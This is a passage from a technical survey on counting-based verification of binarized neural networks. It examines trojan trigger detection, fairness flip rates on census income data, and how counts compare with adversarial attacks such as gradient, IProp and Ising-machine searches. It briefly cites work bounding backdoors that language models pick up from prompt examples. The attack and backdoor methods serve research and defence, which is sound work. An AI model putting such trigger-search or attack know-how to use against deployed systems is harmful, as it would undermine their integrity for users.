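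The tool also found two triggers with at least 80% success in one of the clean networks, for target labels 2 and 5. Pham and Sun suggest they may be universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images. A high success rate on test images therefore does not prove that someone planted a trojan, and test-set success needs a baseline just as counted success does.

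*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) also searches for unknown triggers, but it checks a fixed set of test images and allows a chosen number of misses. A standard verification tool looks for pixel values that give one image the target label, and the method then tests the same values on the other images. If more images miss the target label than the limit allows, the method excludes those values and continues searching. Four of the triggers it found in two small networks worked on about 95% to 97% of test images in the network where it found them. In two larger networks trained on the same data, they worked on 40% to 81%.

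The method can declare a network free of such trojans once the number of images for which it has found no trigger exceeds the number of permitted misses. This is a proof only if every search is complete. The published algorithm treats a search that runs out of time the same as one that proves there is no trigger, so a difficult network could pass because the verifier was too slow.

Both methods concern a limited set of real images or a population of them. Neither counts how many possible images a trigger affects.

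### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Several newer papers prove bounds on trigger success or on what an attacker can achieve, but none of those discussed below uses model counting. Their guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, the training method or the attack, whereas NPAQ takes a finished network and counts over a precisely defined set.

Some bounds concern what an attacker can achieve by altering the training data. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), earlier bounds on attack success are tighter when the attacker controls a larger share of that data. *ICLShield* (2025) studies language models that acquire a trojan from examples in their prompt. It derives an upper limit on the attack's probability of success, and this limit falls as the examples favour the intended task more strongly over the attacker's.

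*RePAIR* (2026) bounds the success that remains after a defence, in networks that label each part of an image separately. The bound combines the original success rate with the chance that the defence fails to find the trigger, the chance that it finds the trigger but fails to repair the damage, and the rate at which it creates new target labels by mistake. Suppose that these values are 90%, 10%, 20% and 1%:

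> 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) + 0.01 = 0.262

At most 26.2% of attacks would then succeed. This limit is only as reliable as the four rates, which someone still has to measure or bound.

*What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) calculates how many random queries are enough to find a working trigger. The method tries random candidates and tests each one on a sample of images. Suppose one candidate in 100 works, every candidate's true success rate is at least ten percentage points from the threshold, and we accept a 5% chance of failure. The formula requires 369 candidates and 515 images for each, or about 190,000 queries. The number grows quickly if working triggers are rarer or closer to the threshold. Like the method of Pham and Sun, this search needs no trigger in advance, but it estimates success from samples instead of counting over all possible images.

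A certificate against poisoned training data guarantees that a limited amount of tampering cannot change a prediction. An earlier method, BagFlip, can't provide one for black-and-white images with ten possible labels if the attacker may also change training labels. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) removes this restriction, so its certificates could cover data like the digit images that Baluta and colleagues used. These certificates limit what an attacker can do during training, but they don't measure how often a trigger works in a network that already contains one.

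## Fairness: how often a sensitive attribute changes the decision

Baluta and colleagues also used NPAQ to estimate how often a BNN changes its income prediction when only the person's marital status, gender or race changes. The prediction changed in about 19% of cases, averaged over four networks and the three attributes. NPAQ counted increases and decreases in predicted income separately, so the results also indicate which group each network favours.

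### Twelve comparisons

Baluta and colleagues trained one network to predict income for each of the four architectures, using Adult, a public set of 48,842 US census records with 14 attributes such as age, education, occupation and working hours. They sorted numerical values into groups and gave each attribute as few bits as possible, for a total of 66. Race, for example, has five categories, so it takes three bits. Three bits can encode eight values, so each formula excludes records with any of the three values that match no category.

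NPAQ was used to compare predictions after three changes: from married to divorced, from female to male and from white to black. For each change, it estimated how many pairs of otherwise identical records keep the same prediction, how many switch to high income (above $50,000) and how many switch to low income. There were 36 counts in all.

The "same", "rises" and "falls" columns give the published estimates as percentages of all pairs. The last three columns are calculated from these estimates and give their total, the flip rate (rises plus falls) and the gap (rises minus falls, in percentage points).

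| Architecture | Change | Same | Rises | Falls | Total | Flip rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Married to divorced | 89.22 | 0.00 | 10.78 | 100.00 | 10.8 | −10.8 |
| 1 | Female to male | 89.17 | 9.13 | 2.07 | 100.37 | 11.2 | +7.1 |
| 1 | White to black | 84.87 | 5.57 | 9.16 | 99.60 | 14.7 | −3.6 |
| 2 | Married to divorced | 76.59 | 4.09 | 20.07 | 100.75 | 24.2 | −16.0 |
| 2 | Female to male | 74.94 | 18.69 | 6.58 | 100.21 | 25.3 | +12.1 |
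| 2 | White to black | 79.82 | 14.34 | 8.63 | 102.79 | 23.0 | +5.7 |
| 3 | Married to divorced | 72.50 | 4.37 | 21.93 | 98.80 | 26.3 | −17.6 |
| 3 | Female to male | 80.04 | 9.34 | 12.11 | 101.49 | 21.5 | −2.8 |
| 3 | White to black | 78.23 | 6.24 | 18.58 | 103.05 | 24.8 | −12.3 |
| 4 | Married to divorced | 81.79 | 3.81 | 13.75 | 99.35 | 17.6 | −9.9 |
| 4 | Female to male | 83.86 | 5.84 | 10.19 | 99.89 | 16.0 | −4.4 |
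| 4 | White to black | 82.21 | 5.84 | 10.35 | 98.40 | 16.2 | −4.5 |

The 12 flip rates average 19.3%, or 18.9% if calculated by subtracting the "same" column from 100%. Baluta and colleagues conclude that most of their models have a "fairness score" of less than 81%, but this is true of only six of the 12 comparisons, and of only two of the four networks when scores are averaged over the attributes.

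Architecture 1 has the lowest estimated flip rate for every attribute. Even the largest difference in the table, between 10.8% and 26.3%, is a factor of only 2.4, which is too small for NPAQ's guarantee to confirm. If the errors are as small as the tests described earlier suggest, architecture 1 has the lowest true flip rates of these four networks, though again this may be due to chance in training.

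A yes/no verifier that looked for a pair with two different predictions would have found one in all 12 comparisons, so its answer would not distinguish a flip rate of 10.8% from one of 26.3%. Finding such a pair seems to be the usual result. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, searched 32 networks with real-valued weights and found such pairs in every one.

For one entry in the table, a yes/no answer would have been more useful than a percentage. In architecture 1, changing a person from married to divorced raises the predicted income in 0.00% of cases. If the exact count is zero, this network never predicts a higher income because of a divorce. But the comparison covers about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairs, so a share that rounds to 0.00% could include more than 100 trillion of them.

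### From two counts to a gap between groups

The rises and falls together give the difference between the two groups' rates of high-income predictions. Take the change from female to male, and let B be the share of pairs in which both people get a high prediction. The woman gets a high prediction in those pairs and in the pairs where the prediction falls. The man gets one in those pairs and in the pairs where it rises:

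> women's rate = B + falls
>
> men's rate = B + rises
>
> men's rate − women's rate = rises − falls

B cancels out, so the men's rate for architecture 1 exceeds the women's by 9.13 − 2.07, or about 7.1 percentage points. For architecture 4, the gap is 5.84 − 10.19, or about −4.4 points, so this network favours women. All these rates give equal weight to every record the encoding permits.

Baluta and colleagues write that a man is "more likely (9.13%)" than a woman (2.07%) to get the higher prediction, but these figures cover only the pairs whose prediction changes. The actual rates of high predictions also include B, the share of pairs in which both the man and the woman get one, and B can't be calculated from the three counts. If B were 40%, the rates would be 49.1% for men and 42.1% for women, a fairly small difference in relative terms. If B were zero, they would be 9.1% and 2.1%, and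 men would get a high prediction more than four times as often. One more count per network, of men with a high prediction, would be enough to calculate B.

The flip rate and the gap can rank networks differently. For gender, architecture 3 has almost twice the flip rate of architecture 1 (21.5% against 11.2%) but less than half the gap (2.8 points against 7.1). Architecture 3 would change its prediction for many people if their gender changed, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancel. The gap can never be larger than the flip rate, but the flip rate can be high even when the gap is zero.

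### The error in a difference

If NPAQ's estimates of the rises and the falls are each within a factor of 1.8 of the true counts, so is their sum. For architecture 1 and gender, the probability that both estimates are this accurate is at least 60%, and in that case the true flip rate is between 6.2% and 20.2%. An estimate based on the count of pairs with the same prediction would allow any flip rate up to 50.5%.

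Subtracting one estimate from the other does not preserve the guarantee. Suppose the rises and falls are both exactly 10%, so the true gap is zero. Estimates of 10.2% and 9.9% would be excellent, but their difference is 0.3 percentage points. When the true gap is zero, only an estimate of exactly zero is within a fixed factor of it.

If the two counts are each off by up to 5%, the gap can be off by about 5% of the flip rate. For architecture 3 and gender, the error could be as large as 1.1 points, when the gap itself is only 2.8 points.

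With errors up to the permitted factor of 1.8, the gap for architecture 1 and gender could be anywhere from 1.3 to 15.3 points in favour of men. For architecture 4, it could be from 15.1 points in favour of women to 4.9 in favour of men, so the guarantee doesn't confirm that the gap reverses between these two networks. The guarantee establishes the direction of only five of the 12 gaps, the four for marital status and the one for architecture 1 and gender. All 12 directions would be right if every estimate were within a factor of 1.13 of the true value.

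### What the totals reveal about accuracy

Every pair's prediction stays the same, rises or falls, so the three true shares must add up to 100%. The 12 totals of the estimated shares range from 98.4% to 103.1% and are on average about one percentage point away from 100%. If each estimate were only within the permitted factor of 1.8 of the true share, the totals could range from 56% to 180%.

NPAQ estimated the three counts separately, so totals this close to 100% would be unlikely if its errors were often large. The percentages must also be shares of the permitted pairs for each comparison, although Baluta and colleagues describe them as shares of the total input space. Dividing by all 2⁶⁶ bit patterns would have given totals far below 100%.

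The check is mainly useful for the largest of the three shares, because a smaller share can be badly wrong with little effect on the total. If the share estimated at 2.07% for architecture 1 were really 3%, correcting it would change the total by less than one point. For architecture 3 and race, the total is 3.05 points above 100%. If the whole error is in the "same" share, the estimate of 78.23% is only about 4% too high. If it is in the falls, the true share is 15.53%, and the estimate of 18.58% is about 20% too high.

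Errors can also cancel. For architecture 2 and gender, the total is 100.21%, but when Baluta and colleagues repeated the count of rises with a much stricter tolerance, the result was about 10% lower. Using the lower count would reduce the share of rises from 18.69% to 16.9%, the total to 98.4% and the gap from 12.1 points to 10.3. The totals are therefore good evidence of errors of a few percent in the "same" column, but errors of 10% or more in the smaller shares could go unnoticed.

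### Does a divorce raise or lower the prediction?

The published table labels the rises ">" and the falls "<", but the text is inconsistent about what these symbols mean. For gender and race, Baluta and colleagues treat ">" as a change from low to high income. For example, they write that a change from white to black raises the prediction in architecture 2, where the ">" share is larger. They then list architecture 2 again among the networks with the opposite tendency, where they must mean architecture 3. For marital status, the "<" share is larger in all four networks, so under that reading a change from married to divorced should usually lower the prediction, but they write that it consistently changes the prediction from low to high.

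The counts from the tests of NPAQ's tolerance help to resolve this. They are for architecture 2, and their caption describes them as changes from at most $50,000 to more than $50,000. If they are the same counts as in the ">" column, dividing each by its percentage should give the number of pairs in that comparison. Multiplying that number by the number of values the attribute can take should then give the total number of permitted records, which must be the same for all three attributes.

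| Attribute | Count of rises | Share in the ">" column | Pairs | Values | Permitted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.59 × 10¹⁸ | 18.69% | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Race | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 14.34% | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Marital status | 9.9 × 10¹⁶ | 4.09% | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |

The three results agree to within 1%. Using the "<" share for marital status (20.07%) instead would give 3.4 × 10¹⁸ records, a fifth of the number from the other two attributes. So ">" means a rise for all three attributes.

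The sentence about marital status could still be right if the formula compared the two people in the opposite order, from divorced to married, but then the column heading would be wrong and the four gaps for marital status would change sign. Baluta and colleagues mention "Divorced" first when they describe this query. Still, this order seems less likely, because married people in the census data earn more than $50,000 much more often than divorced people, and a network trained on these data would probably learn that.

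An earlier definition may have caused the confusion. In the June 2019 preprint, Baluta and colleagues defined the first of the two directional formulas as a change from high to low. In the published version, they defined it as an increase but left the table and the sentence about marital status unchanged. Baluta repeats both in her 2023 thesis. Baluta and colleagues provide input files for rerunning the fairness queries, including one for marital status, so anyone can check which value comes first, but the flip rates are the same either way.

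### Male wives and divorced husbands

The 48,842 census records in the Adult data are a tiny fraction of the 1.7 × 10¹⁹ records that the encoding permits, and many of the remaining records make no sense. For example, one of the 14 attributes is the person's role in the household, and its six values include "husband" and "wife". If the networks received this attribute, changing only a wife's gender produces a male wife, and changing only a husband's marital status produces a divorced husband. The training data contain practically no such people, so a network's predictions for them are largely arbitrary.

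With equal weight on all records, "husband" or "wife" appears in about a third of the pairs. Each of these pairs contains a contradictory record, which is a male wife or female husband in the gender comparison and a divorced husband or wife in the marital comparison. This share is larger than any flip rate in the table, so in principle every change of prediction for gender and marital status could come from such a pair. That is unlikely, but the counts can't rule it out.

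The gender gaps also suggest that unusual records influence the results. In the census data, a larger share of men than women earn over $50,000, but two of the four networks favour women. A network may have learned most of the difference from household role, occupation and working hours, and used gender only for small corrections. When those other attributes vary freely, the corrections no longer reflect anything in the data.

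An analyst could exclude contradictory records by adding a few conditions to the formulas, which already exclude meaningless race values. For husbands and wives, changing the role along with the gender would make more sense, so that a wife becomes a husband. Neither change would make the remaining records equally common in reality. For networks that divide the input space into regions with a single label each, *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) instead adds up the probability of each region under a chosen distribution of inputs and calculates fairness measures from the results. These measures can describe a realistic population, but only as well as the chosen distribution does.

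### Individuals and groups

The flip rate measures individual fairness, here meaning that two people who differ only in a protected attribute should get the same decision. Group fairness compares whole groups, such as by checking whether men and women receive high predictions equally often. The gap in the table would measure group fairness only if men and women had the same distribution of jobs, working hours and every other attribute.

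In reality, attributes such as working hours are correlated with gender. Suppose a network predicts a high income for everyone who works more than 45 hours a week, and 40% of men and 20% of women do. Changing someone's gender never changes the prediction, so the flip rate and the gap calculated from the counts are both zero. But among real people, the rate of high-income predictions is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women. Removing gender from the inputs doesn't help, because a network can often infer a sensitive attribute from the others, as *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* notes.

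The two kinds of fairness can also conflict. A company could close the gap in this example by requiring fewer hours for women, but the flip rate would then rise from zero because some people would get a different decision if only their gender changed.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) samples a network's behaviour to learn a Markov chain, a model made of states and the probabilities of moving between them. It then checks group fairness on this model instead of the network. The results depend on the sampled inputs, so they can reflect correlations that a uniform count leaves out.

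The 2019 counts also cover only part of individual fairness. The five race categories form ten pairs and the seven marital categories form 21, but Baluta and colleagues tested only one pair of each. They changed only one attribute at a time. A network could treat black men and white women very differently even if changing race or sex alone had little effect.

### Proving a minimum instead of estimating a count

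Several later tools check the individual fairness of networks with real-valued weights over the whole input space, and some return only a yes/no answer. *CertiFair*, by Khedr and Shoukry, either proves that a network treats all similar individuals alike or returns a pair that it treats differently. *Fairify* (2022) divides the input space into parts, simplifies the network for each part and passes the result to an SMT solver, a SAT solver extended to handle arithmetic.

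FairQuant, a tool by Kim and colleagues, reports the share of individuals it has proved are treated equally. It calculates lower and upper limits on the network's output for a region of inputs, first for women and then for men. If the limits show that everyone in the region gets the same decision, the tool adds the region to the share proven fair. If they show that all women get one decision and all men the other, it adds the region to the share proven unfair. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats the check on each part.

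Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for hiring decisions. Applicants have an interview score from 1 to 5 and from zero to five years of experience, so there are 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same score and experience. For scores of 4 and 5, the output is between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. A positive output means a positive decision, so both applicants in each of these 12 pairs get a positive decision, and the tool has proved fairness for 40% of the space. A further split proves fairness for the six pairs with a score of 3, raising the share to 60%. At least one of the remaining 12 pairs gets different decisions, so the true share is between 60% and 97%.

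They tested the tool on networks for four datasets, including 12 networks for the Adult data with gender as the protected attribute. For these 12, the tool proved equal treatment for 19% to 91% of the input space, in less than a second to eight minutes. The table shows two of these 12, one network for a credit dataset (German) and one for a dataset on reoffending (Compas).

| Dataset and attribute | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Proven equal | Proven different | Undecided |
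|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 24 | 85.24% | 90.68% | 0% | 9.31% |
| Adult, gender | 128 | 85.19% | 19.12% | 0% | 80.87% |
| German, age | 124 | 69.33% | 99.80% | 0% | 0.19% |
| Compas, race | 2,000 | 72.01% | 98.23% | 1.76% | 0% |

The results don't prove that the first network is fairer than the second, although it looks much fairer. The tool found 71,012 unequal pairs in the second network, a negligible share of such a large space. That network's true flip rate could be anywhere from close to zero to 80.87%. Much of the uncertainty comes from a time-saving rule. After 15 splits, if the tool finds one unequal pair in a region, it stops and leaves the whole region undecided.

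FairQuant proves that the first network's flip rate is at most 9.31%, which is the kind of result a developer would need to show that a network meets a requirement. But a low proven share may only mean that the tool stopped early. NPAQ's estimates limit the flip rate from both sides, so they are better suited to comparing networks. However, their guarantee is loose and can fail.

The German network's result of 99.80% may be easy to achieve. About 70% of applicants in that dataset are good credit risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about as accurate and would treat all pairs equally.

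The shares for the seven Compas networks are exact because nothing was left undecided. Each unequal pair that Kim and colleagues report corresponds to 0.16% of the space, which suggests that there are only 625 pairs, few enough for a simple program to try them all. The other datasets have far larger spaces, with over 435 trillion possible individuals for the German data.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

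Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, generalised FairQuant's approach to other kinds of models and found that it was slow and could give only a lower bound on the fair share. Their tool, BoxQTE, gives a lower and an upper bound, which get closer together the longer it runs. It works on tree ensembles, models that combine the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into boxes, such as "income below 300 and age under 50". Inputs within the same overlap of boxes from all the trees get the same prediction, so BoxQTE can use an SMT solver to search for pairs of overlaps that contain unequal treatment, instead of examining individual inputs.

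Zhao and colleagues also use a broader definition of unfairness, under which an input counts as fair only if no change to the sensitive attribute alters its prediction. For race in the Adult data, this would cover all five categories, so the flip rate would be at least as high as for white and black alone. Their definition also lets the other attributes differ slightly, because two applicants whose incomes differ by a few dollars should arguably get the same decision. With this tolerance, almost any useful model would count as unfair near the boundary between its two decisions. They therefore consider only inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a chosen threshold.

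BNNs with binary inputs also have a finite number of input regions, but BoxQTE doesn't apply to them directly. A decision tree tests one attribute at a time, whereas a neuron adds up many inputs, so the inputs that activate it don't form a box.

Other recent papers try to find or remove the cause of unequal treatment instead of measuring how common it is. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) examines whether biased labels in the training data could have affected the prediction for a particular person. It changes some of those labels but not the person's record, whereas NPAQ changes the record and keeps the trained network fixed. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is about repairing trained networks.

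*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) builds individual fairness into training, so the trained network provably satisfies it. If the proof covers every input and every value of the sensitive attribute, the flip rate is zero and counting is unnecessary. Such a network could still predict high incomes for men more often than for women, because it can rely on working hours or occupation.

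## How the counts compare with attacks and random sampling

An image may have an adversarial input that no attack finds, or so many that random flips hit one every few tries. A yes/no verifier determines whether any exist, an attack shows whether a particular search finds one, and counting or random sampling measures how common they are. Researchers have rarely applied all three to the same networks. For nearly every published result on the trojan and fairness questions that NPAQ was built to handle, random sampling would have taken seconds to give estimates with stronger guarantees.

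### One region, three questions

There are 5,051 inputs within two pixel flips of a 100-pixel image. If exactly one of them gets a different label, a verifier that only checks whether such an input exists returns "yes". Someone who flips pixels at random has a 1 in 5,051 chance of finding it on each try and would probably give up first.

An attacker who can query the network can do better with a simple greedy attack. It tests all 100 single-pixel flips, keeps the one that brings the network closest to outputting a wrong label, and then tests the 99 possible second flips, for a total of 199 tests. The attack finds the adversarial input if the flip it kept is one of the two that produce that input, and otherwise misses it.

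Now suppose that 561 of the 5,051 inputs, the 2019 average for architecture 1, get a different label. The yes/no answer is the same, but one random try in nine finds one of them.

| Inputs with a different label | Does one exist? | Chance of a hit in one random try | In 100 random tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | yes | 0.02% | 2% |
| 561 | yes | 11.1% | over 99.99% |

An attack can do worse than random sampling here. Some gradient attacks compute only one candidate and fail if it isn't among the 561, while 26 random tries would have had a 95% chance of success.

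Another difference is that attack studies report the share of images on which the attack succeeds, while a count gives the share of perturbations around one image that are adversarial. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images, at least 60 have an adversarial input nearby. The other 40 may have none, or the attack may have failed to find one. The success rate also doesn't measure how many perturbations around each image would have worked.

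### The attack study behind NPAQ's test

Baluta and colleagues used a gradient attack only to produce training data for their hardened networks. They don't report how often any attack succeeded on the 30 images for which they counted adversarial inputs, so we can't tell from their results whether a network with twice as many adversarial inputs is also easier to attack.

Researchers used counting to test an attack study's claim that plain BNNs may be more robust than adversarially trained ones. In that study, *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) trained convolutional networks on full-size greyscale MNIST digits. Some networks had real-valued weights, others had binary weights and activations in the hidden layers, and a third group added a small learned scaling factor to the binary layers. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which changes each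 pixel by up to ε, where 1 is the difference between black and white.

The table shows the share of test images that the largest networks still classified correctly, so higher is better. In the "direct" columns, the attacker uses the network's own gradient. In the "transferred" column, the attacker can't see the weights, so they train a small substitute network on labels obtained from the target, starting with 150 images. They then attack the substitute and try the resulting images on the target.

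| Network | Adversarial training | Direct, ε = 0.1 | Direct, ε = 0.3 | Transferred, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued | no | 74% | 17% | 73% |
| Real-valued | yes | 83% | 70% | 80% |
| Binary | no | 89% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary | yes | 79% | 58% | 50% |
| Binary, scaled | no | 73% | 16% | 54% |
| Binary, scaled | yes | 84% | 41% | 70% |

The claim seems to come from the two binary rows without scaling. Under the direct attack at ε = 0.1, the plain network keeps 89% accuracy and the hardened one keeps 79%.

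At ε = 0.3, the plain binary network keeps 78% accuracy under the direct attack, which uses knowledge of its weights, but only 39% under the transferred attack, which doesn't. Knowing more about a network can't make it harder to attack, so the direct attack must have missed many adversarial inputs. Under the transferred attack, the hardened network does better than the plain one, 50% to 39%. In the two smaller sizes, the plain network is slightly ahead, but by less than the reported variation between runs.

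Galloway and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which the attack has no useful gradient to follow but the network remains just as vulnerable, and they warn of a "false notion of security". In one of their unscaled binary networks, the class scores were about four times as large as in the others. Scores that large saturate the function that turns them into probabilities, so the gradient almost vanishes. The scaling factor removes this effect, and the plain scaled network's accuracy under direct attack is only 16% at ε = 0.3.

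Adversarial training also worked much better with a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps instead of one large one. Galloway and colleagues trained the largest scaled binary network this way, and it kept 96.8% accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 85.6% at ε = 0.3. The real-valued network trained the same way kept 95.9% and 85%.

NPAQ's finding that plain networks had fewer adversarial inputs in 11 of 16 comparisons therefore does not confirm the earlier result, which probably had more to do with the attack than with the networks. The two studies also measure different things. NPAQ uses black and white images, and its perturbations flip whole pixels. When a greyscale image is converted to black and white, a change of 0.1 in the greyscale values flips only the pixels already close to the threshold.

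Counting has an advantage over gradient-based attacks because it doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't distort its results. Masking may still have affected NPAQ's comparison indirectly. If the gradient attack found few inputs that the networks misclassified, adversarial training would have done little to make them more robust.

Baluta and colleagues also suggest that counts could refute claims that BNNs are intrinsically more robust than real-valued networks. That would require comparing the two, but NPAQ can't produce counts for real-valued networks, and their experiment includes only BNNs.

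### Success depends on effort

An attack's result can vary greatly with the time spent on it, even though the network and its adversarial inputs stay the same. Galloway and colleagues also tried the Carlini-Wagner attack, which repeatedly adjusts an image to get a chosen wrong label with as little change as possible. After 100 steps, all but two of the real-valued networks had zero accuracy, and the better of those two had 1.8%. The largest plain binary network had 22%, and its adversarially trained version had 29%. After 1,000 steps, both binary networks had 19%, so the apparent benefit of adversarial training had disappeared.

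They also tested a network that draws the binary weights of one layer at random each time it runs, so an attack that takes many steps runs against a slightly different network at each step. The smallest such network kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps and 38% after 1,000. NPAQ's method doesn't directly apply to it, because an input can receive different labels on different runs, so there is no single Boolean function to count over.

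### Attacks designed for BNNs

Gradients are unreliable for attacking a BNN, even without masking. Each neuron outputs +1 or −1, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, and the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient attacks replace each neuron's step function with a sloping line and follow the gradient of this approximate network. In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina give an example with three hidden layers of 30 neurons where the approximate network's outputs behave quite differently from those of the real network.

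Two proposed attacks work on the real network. The first encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a 0/1 variable, and the solver looks for the allowed perturbation that gives the target label the largest lead over the current one. If the solver finishes, the result is the best possible attack.

The other attack, IProp, splits the problem into layers and works backwards:

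1. It works out which values of the last hidden layer would favour the target label most.
2. It selects a few neurons that don't yet have the desired value, at first 5% of the layer.
3. It asks a solver for values in the layer below that would produce as many of the desired values as possible, and repeats this down to the first hidden layer.
4. It looks for a permitted change to the image that produces the values wanted there, and keeps the change if the target label's score improves relative to the current label's.

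It then starts again with other neurons. It selects only a few at a time because a small change to the image can rarely produce all the desired values at once.

Khalil and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The target was always the label with the second-highest score. On small networks with small perturbations, IProp succeeded almost as often as the exact method. It also beat a repeated version of the gradient attack for nearly all networks and perturbation sizes. Khalil and colleagues describe the gradient attack as often "severely suboptimal". The gradient attack made little progress after about 30 seconds, while IProp continued to improve. IProp often did even better when it started from the result of a five-second gradient attack.

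The exact method soon became too slow as the networks and pixel changes grew. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, it averaged 27 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 777 seconds for one with two layers of 200. With larger changes, most runs reached the 30-minute limit.

When the IProp attack finds no adversarial input, either none exists or the attack missed one, and only an exact method can determine which. Counting these failures as evidence of robustness treats both cases alike.

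### Exact yes/no verification

Exact verifiers close this gap by proving, image by image, that no adversarial input exists. Their usual measure is verifiable accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted perturbation changes the label. Verifiable accuracy can never exceed accuracy under an attack. If a network has 80% accuracy under an attack but 65% verifiable accuracy, and the verifier finished on every image, then the attack missed an adversarial input for 15% of the images.

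*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents the first exact results of this kind for non-trivial convolutional BNNs on MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR10. Its tool, EEV, uses a SAT solver that processes the neurons' threshold tests directly, and training methods that make the networks easier for the solver to handle, for example by removing many of the connections. EEV was hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verification of real-valued networks with the same architecture, and the verifiable accuracy was comparable in most cases. Verifying BNNs also avoids the rounding errors that can make verifiers for real-valued networks give wrong answers, because a BNN's threshold tests reduce to whole-number arithmetic.

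These networks are of a different kind from the small, fully connected ones in the 2019 counting benchmark. Yes/no verification goes further partly because it can stop early. As Kim and Luedtke (2025) explain in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, the solver can stop once it finds a permitted input on which a wrong label wins, or once it proves that no wrong label's lead can exceed zero. It doesn't need to find the largest lead. A counter that finds one adversarial input must still work out how many there are.

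Integer programming solvers obtain such upper limits by temporarily letting the neurons' 0/1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. For BNNs, the resulting limits are often far too high to prove anything, and the solver has to split the problem into many cases. Kim and Luedtke reduce the number of cases by working forwards through the network and looking for neurons whose output can't change. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is 12 for the original image, and the neuron outputs +1 if the sum is zero or more. Each flipped pixel changes the sum by 2, so the sum is at least 2 for every image within five flips. The solver can fix this neuron at +1 and use that value when it examines the next layer.

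Kim and Luedtke also put all the possible wrong labels into one problem. For ten digits, earlier methods had to solve nine problems, one for each wrong label. With both changes, the solver could verify BNNs against larger perturbations than earlier integer programming methods could within a time limit. Kim and Luedtke treat counting as a different problem from theirs, and note that the attack by Khalil and colleagues can show that an image is vulnerable but never that it is safe.

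### Searching with Ising machines

Two papers from 2026 search for adversarial inputs with Ising machines, devices built to minimise a sum of terms that each involve at most two 0/1 variables. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Singh, Saeedi and Zhang, 2026) encodes the network and the limit on flips as such a sum. Every violated condition adds a penalty, so a solution without penalties contains a real adversarial input.

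They tried this on four digit-recognition networks, each with one hidden layer of seven neurons. One solver, the Free Energy Machine, satisfied every condition on all four problems, and running the altered images through the networks confirmed that the labels had changed. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and over time accepts fewer that make the solution worse, succeeded on the two smallest problems. The commercial solver Gurobi, which they stopped early, left between two and eight conditions unsatisfied each time.

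The perturbations could be very large, however, and the networks were inaccurate to begin with:

| Image size | Test accuracy | Pixels that could change | Flips allowed | Flips as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 43% | 16 | 8 | 32% |
| 7 × 7 | 41% | 32 | 32 | 65% |
| 11 × 11 | 62% | 64 | 32 | 26% |
| 28 × 28 | 66% | 256 | 128 | 16% |

A label change is unsurprising when a third of the image may change. Singh and colleagues don't report how often random flips within the same limits would have changed the label. For the smallest network, a program could try all 39,203 permitted perturbations in about 0.04 seconds, at the million inputs per second assumed earlier, and get both the yes/no answer and the exact count. Trying all 2³² possible perturbations for the second network would take a little over an hour.

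In another test, on a two-class network with three layers of three neurons, a special-purpose chip from Fujitsu found a valid solution in 0.37 seconds, compared with 61 seconds for Gurobi and 3.6 seconds for simulated annealing. A quantum annealer's best result satisfied only 356 of 1,273 conditions. These searches can only prove that a BNN isn't robust, because an adversarial input may still exist when a search finds nothing. Singh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method can tell whether a BNN is robust.

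Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, found that a solution can be useful without satisfying every condition. They take the flipped pixels from an imperfect solution, run the altered image through the network and check whether the label changes. They tested six problems on networks that distinguish 0s from 1s, using a simulation of their chip and, for comparison, simulated annealing. Each solver apparently generated 2,000 solutions per problem. The simulated chip produced between 53 and 1,510 successful attacks per problem and simulated annealing between 197 and 1,110, with simulated annealing producing more on four of the six. The chip's main advantage would be speed, which Vadlamani and colleagues project to be 178 times that of an ordinary processor.

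These success rates don't measure the fraction of inputs in a region that are adversarial. Each region has only one such fraction, but the two solvers' counts differed. On one problem, 53 of the chip's solutions and 197 of simulated annealing's changed the label, although both searched the same region around the same image. On another, the chip had 994 successes and simulated annealing had 526. The solvers favour some inputs over others and may return the same one many times, so the number of successes depends on the search as much as on the network.

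### When random sampling is enough

When inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the probability that each draw is a hit equals the fraction that a counter would calculate, so the share of hits estimates that fraction directly. Sampling needs no formula or SAT solver, and it works for any network that can be run.

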